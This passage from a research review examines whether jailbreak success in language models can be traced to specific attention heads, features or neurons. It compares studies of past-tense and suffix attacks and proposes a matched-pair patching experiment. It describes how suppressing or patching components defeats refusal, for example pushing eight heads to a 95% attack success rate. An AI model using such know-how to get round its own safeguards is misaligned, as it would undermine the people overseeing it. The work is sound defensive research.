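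It would be fairer to train the random heads harder, until they also reached an ASR of 13%. If over-refusal were then about 66%, the selected heads would only be easier to train, but if it were 80%, selecting heads would have made the defence more precise.

The control has other limits. It is a single random draw of ten heads, and with 100 requests, a gap of 12 points is only about two standard errors. The random heads also tend to be in later layers, with six of the ten in layer 18 or later, compared with one of the 11 selected heads.

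Excluding every head in the failure circuits also ruled out the most useful comparison, between multipliers on those heads and multipliers on the selected heads. The failure circuits contain heads that matter for refusal in general. If multipliers on them worked equally well, subtracting the failure circuits would have added nothing to the repair.

The control shows that the same training affects refusal more through the selected heads than through these ten, but it doesn't show that the past-tense attack works through the selected heads.

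### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the location

Research on factual knowledge ran into this problem earlier. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing, a form of patching that locates facts in a model. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations around one layer. The score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

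$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about the Space Needle, but only 0.001 with noise. A layer that brought the probability back to 0.462 would score 0.5.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing the layer that tracing identifies is the best way to change a fact, as it should be if tracing finds where the model stores it. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit. Even for a kind of edit designed to resemble tracing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using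 the scores to choose a layer.

A model can apparently carry information in one place and still be easy to change in another. Similarly, a repair might stop an attack by strengthening a step in refusal that comes after the one the attack affects.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran the experiment closest to Park and colleagues' control. They used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca 7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same procedure on random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and many studies would have run no further tests.

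They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads:

$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the layer, $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ converts head $h$'s output into the residual stream. Training chooses $a$ and $b_h$, but $b_h$ must be zero for every head outside the set. With these edits, randomly chosen heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning all the layers. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five of them matched that result on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

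Even an edit to one head can use information from the other heads in its layer, because the vector $b_h$ restricts only where the edit writes, while $a$ can read every head. Park and colleagues' multipliers can only rescale what a head already produces, which may be one reason why the choice of heads still made some difference in their experiment.

Training can also move the mechanism it is supposed to repair. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that attention circuits tend to shift to other components during training, while MLP circuits mostly stay in place. It uses this to explain why studies on removing factual knowledge report a large advantage for training localized components over random ones, when its own earlier experiments didn't. If that is right, a list of heads is a less dependable guide to retraining than a list of MLP neurons. Ten of Park and colleagues' 11 heads did drop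 off the success-only list after the repair.

Localization may still work in some cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a few localized heads can remove a particular capability. Ablation can't add a new function to a head, so it is stronger evidence than a trained repair that the capability depends on those heads, provided that ablating other heads does less damage.

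### The main studies against the four claims

In this table, "untested" means that the study reports no experiment that bears directly on the claim.

| Study | Production | Need | Mediation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, past-tense heads | Untested | Partial: zeroing cut the ASR from 42% to 29% | Estimated from gradients only | Partial: random heads did little when zeroed but a lot when trained |
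| Yin and colleagues, suppressed heads | Yes: pushing 8 heads gave an ASR of 95% | Untested | Untested: attacks suppress the heads, but no test restored them | Partial: random heads did little, but the pushes differed in strength |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues, attention to suffixes | Yes: patching turned most failures into successes | Yes: blocking the route stopped nearly all attacks | Yes, for one attack family in one small model | Partial: other routes mattered little, but the tests didn't isolate heads |
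| Kumar and Ahuja, SAE directions | Untested | Yes, judged by the first token | Partial: patches restored refused values, but random token matching worked too | Untested against random patches |
| Yeo and colleagues, refusal features | Yes: suppressing them produced harmful answers | Untested | Correlation only: they fell further in successes | Partial: shared features mattered more than category features |
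| Wagle and colleagues, transcoder features | Untested | Not found in four attempts | Correlation only | Untested |
| Swain and Dutta, refusal features | Yes: removing one often ended a refusal | Rarely, restoring one at a time | Mixed: attacks weakened some and strengthened others | Partial: a test on related features had a random control |
| Li and colleagues, refusal neurons | Partial: refusals fell by 9–33 points | Untested | Untested: no jailbreaks | Yes for single neurons, untested for the whole set |
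| Lai and colleagues, experts | Partial: refusals fell by about 20 points | Untested | Correlation only | Untested against random experts |

Production has the most support, but much of that evidence comes from plain requests with no attack. Mediation would explain why real attacks succeed, but it has the least support. Only Ben-Tov and colleagues both patched between successes and failures on the same request and blocked the attack's route. They patched all the attention heads together.

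### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would begin with matched pairs of prompts from the same attack family, where both make the same request but one succeeds and the other fails. Researchers would run every prompt many times, have people check the success and failure labels, and keep the pairs in which one prompt nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails.

The researchers would then choose components using some of the attack families, and publish the list before testing it on requests and families not used in the search. This would prevent them from adjusting the list to fit the results.

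On each new pair of prompts, researchers would patch the whole list of components in both directions and judge the model's complete replies. The patched values would come from the other prompt in the pair, so the changes would be no larger than the difference between a real success and a real failure. The researchers would also leave out components so late in the model that they carry the finished decision, and repeat the patches while holding later neurons within their normal range.

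Good controls would sit at similar depths to the listed components and affect refusal of plain requests just as strongly when ablated, but differ little between successful and failed attacks. Random heads would be too weak a test, because most have little influence on refusal. The researchers would change the controls by the same amount as the listed components. If that stopped just as many attacks, comparing successes with failures would have identified only components that influence refusal in general. They would also apply the same patches to harmless requests, to check whether the model had started to refuse everything.

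If patching the listed components restored refusal in 40% of successful attacks and patching the controls restored it in 20%, an experiment with about 80 attacks in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need more attacks if many prompts shared a template.

The three rival views predict different results when components are restored to the values they had in refused attempts. If a few heads account for most successful attacks, restoring those heads should also stop attacks from families that weren't used to find them. If each attack needs its own explanation, restoring the components found from one set of attacks should stop those attacks but few others. If success is spread over redundant routes, restoring a few components should leave most attacks working, and refusals should return only when many are restored.
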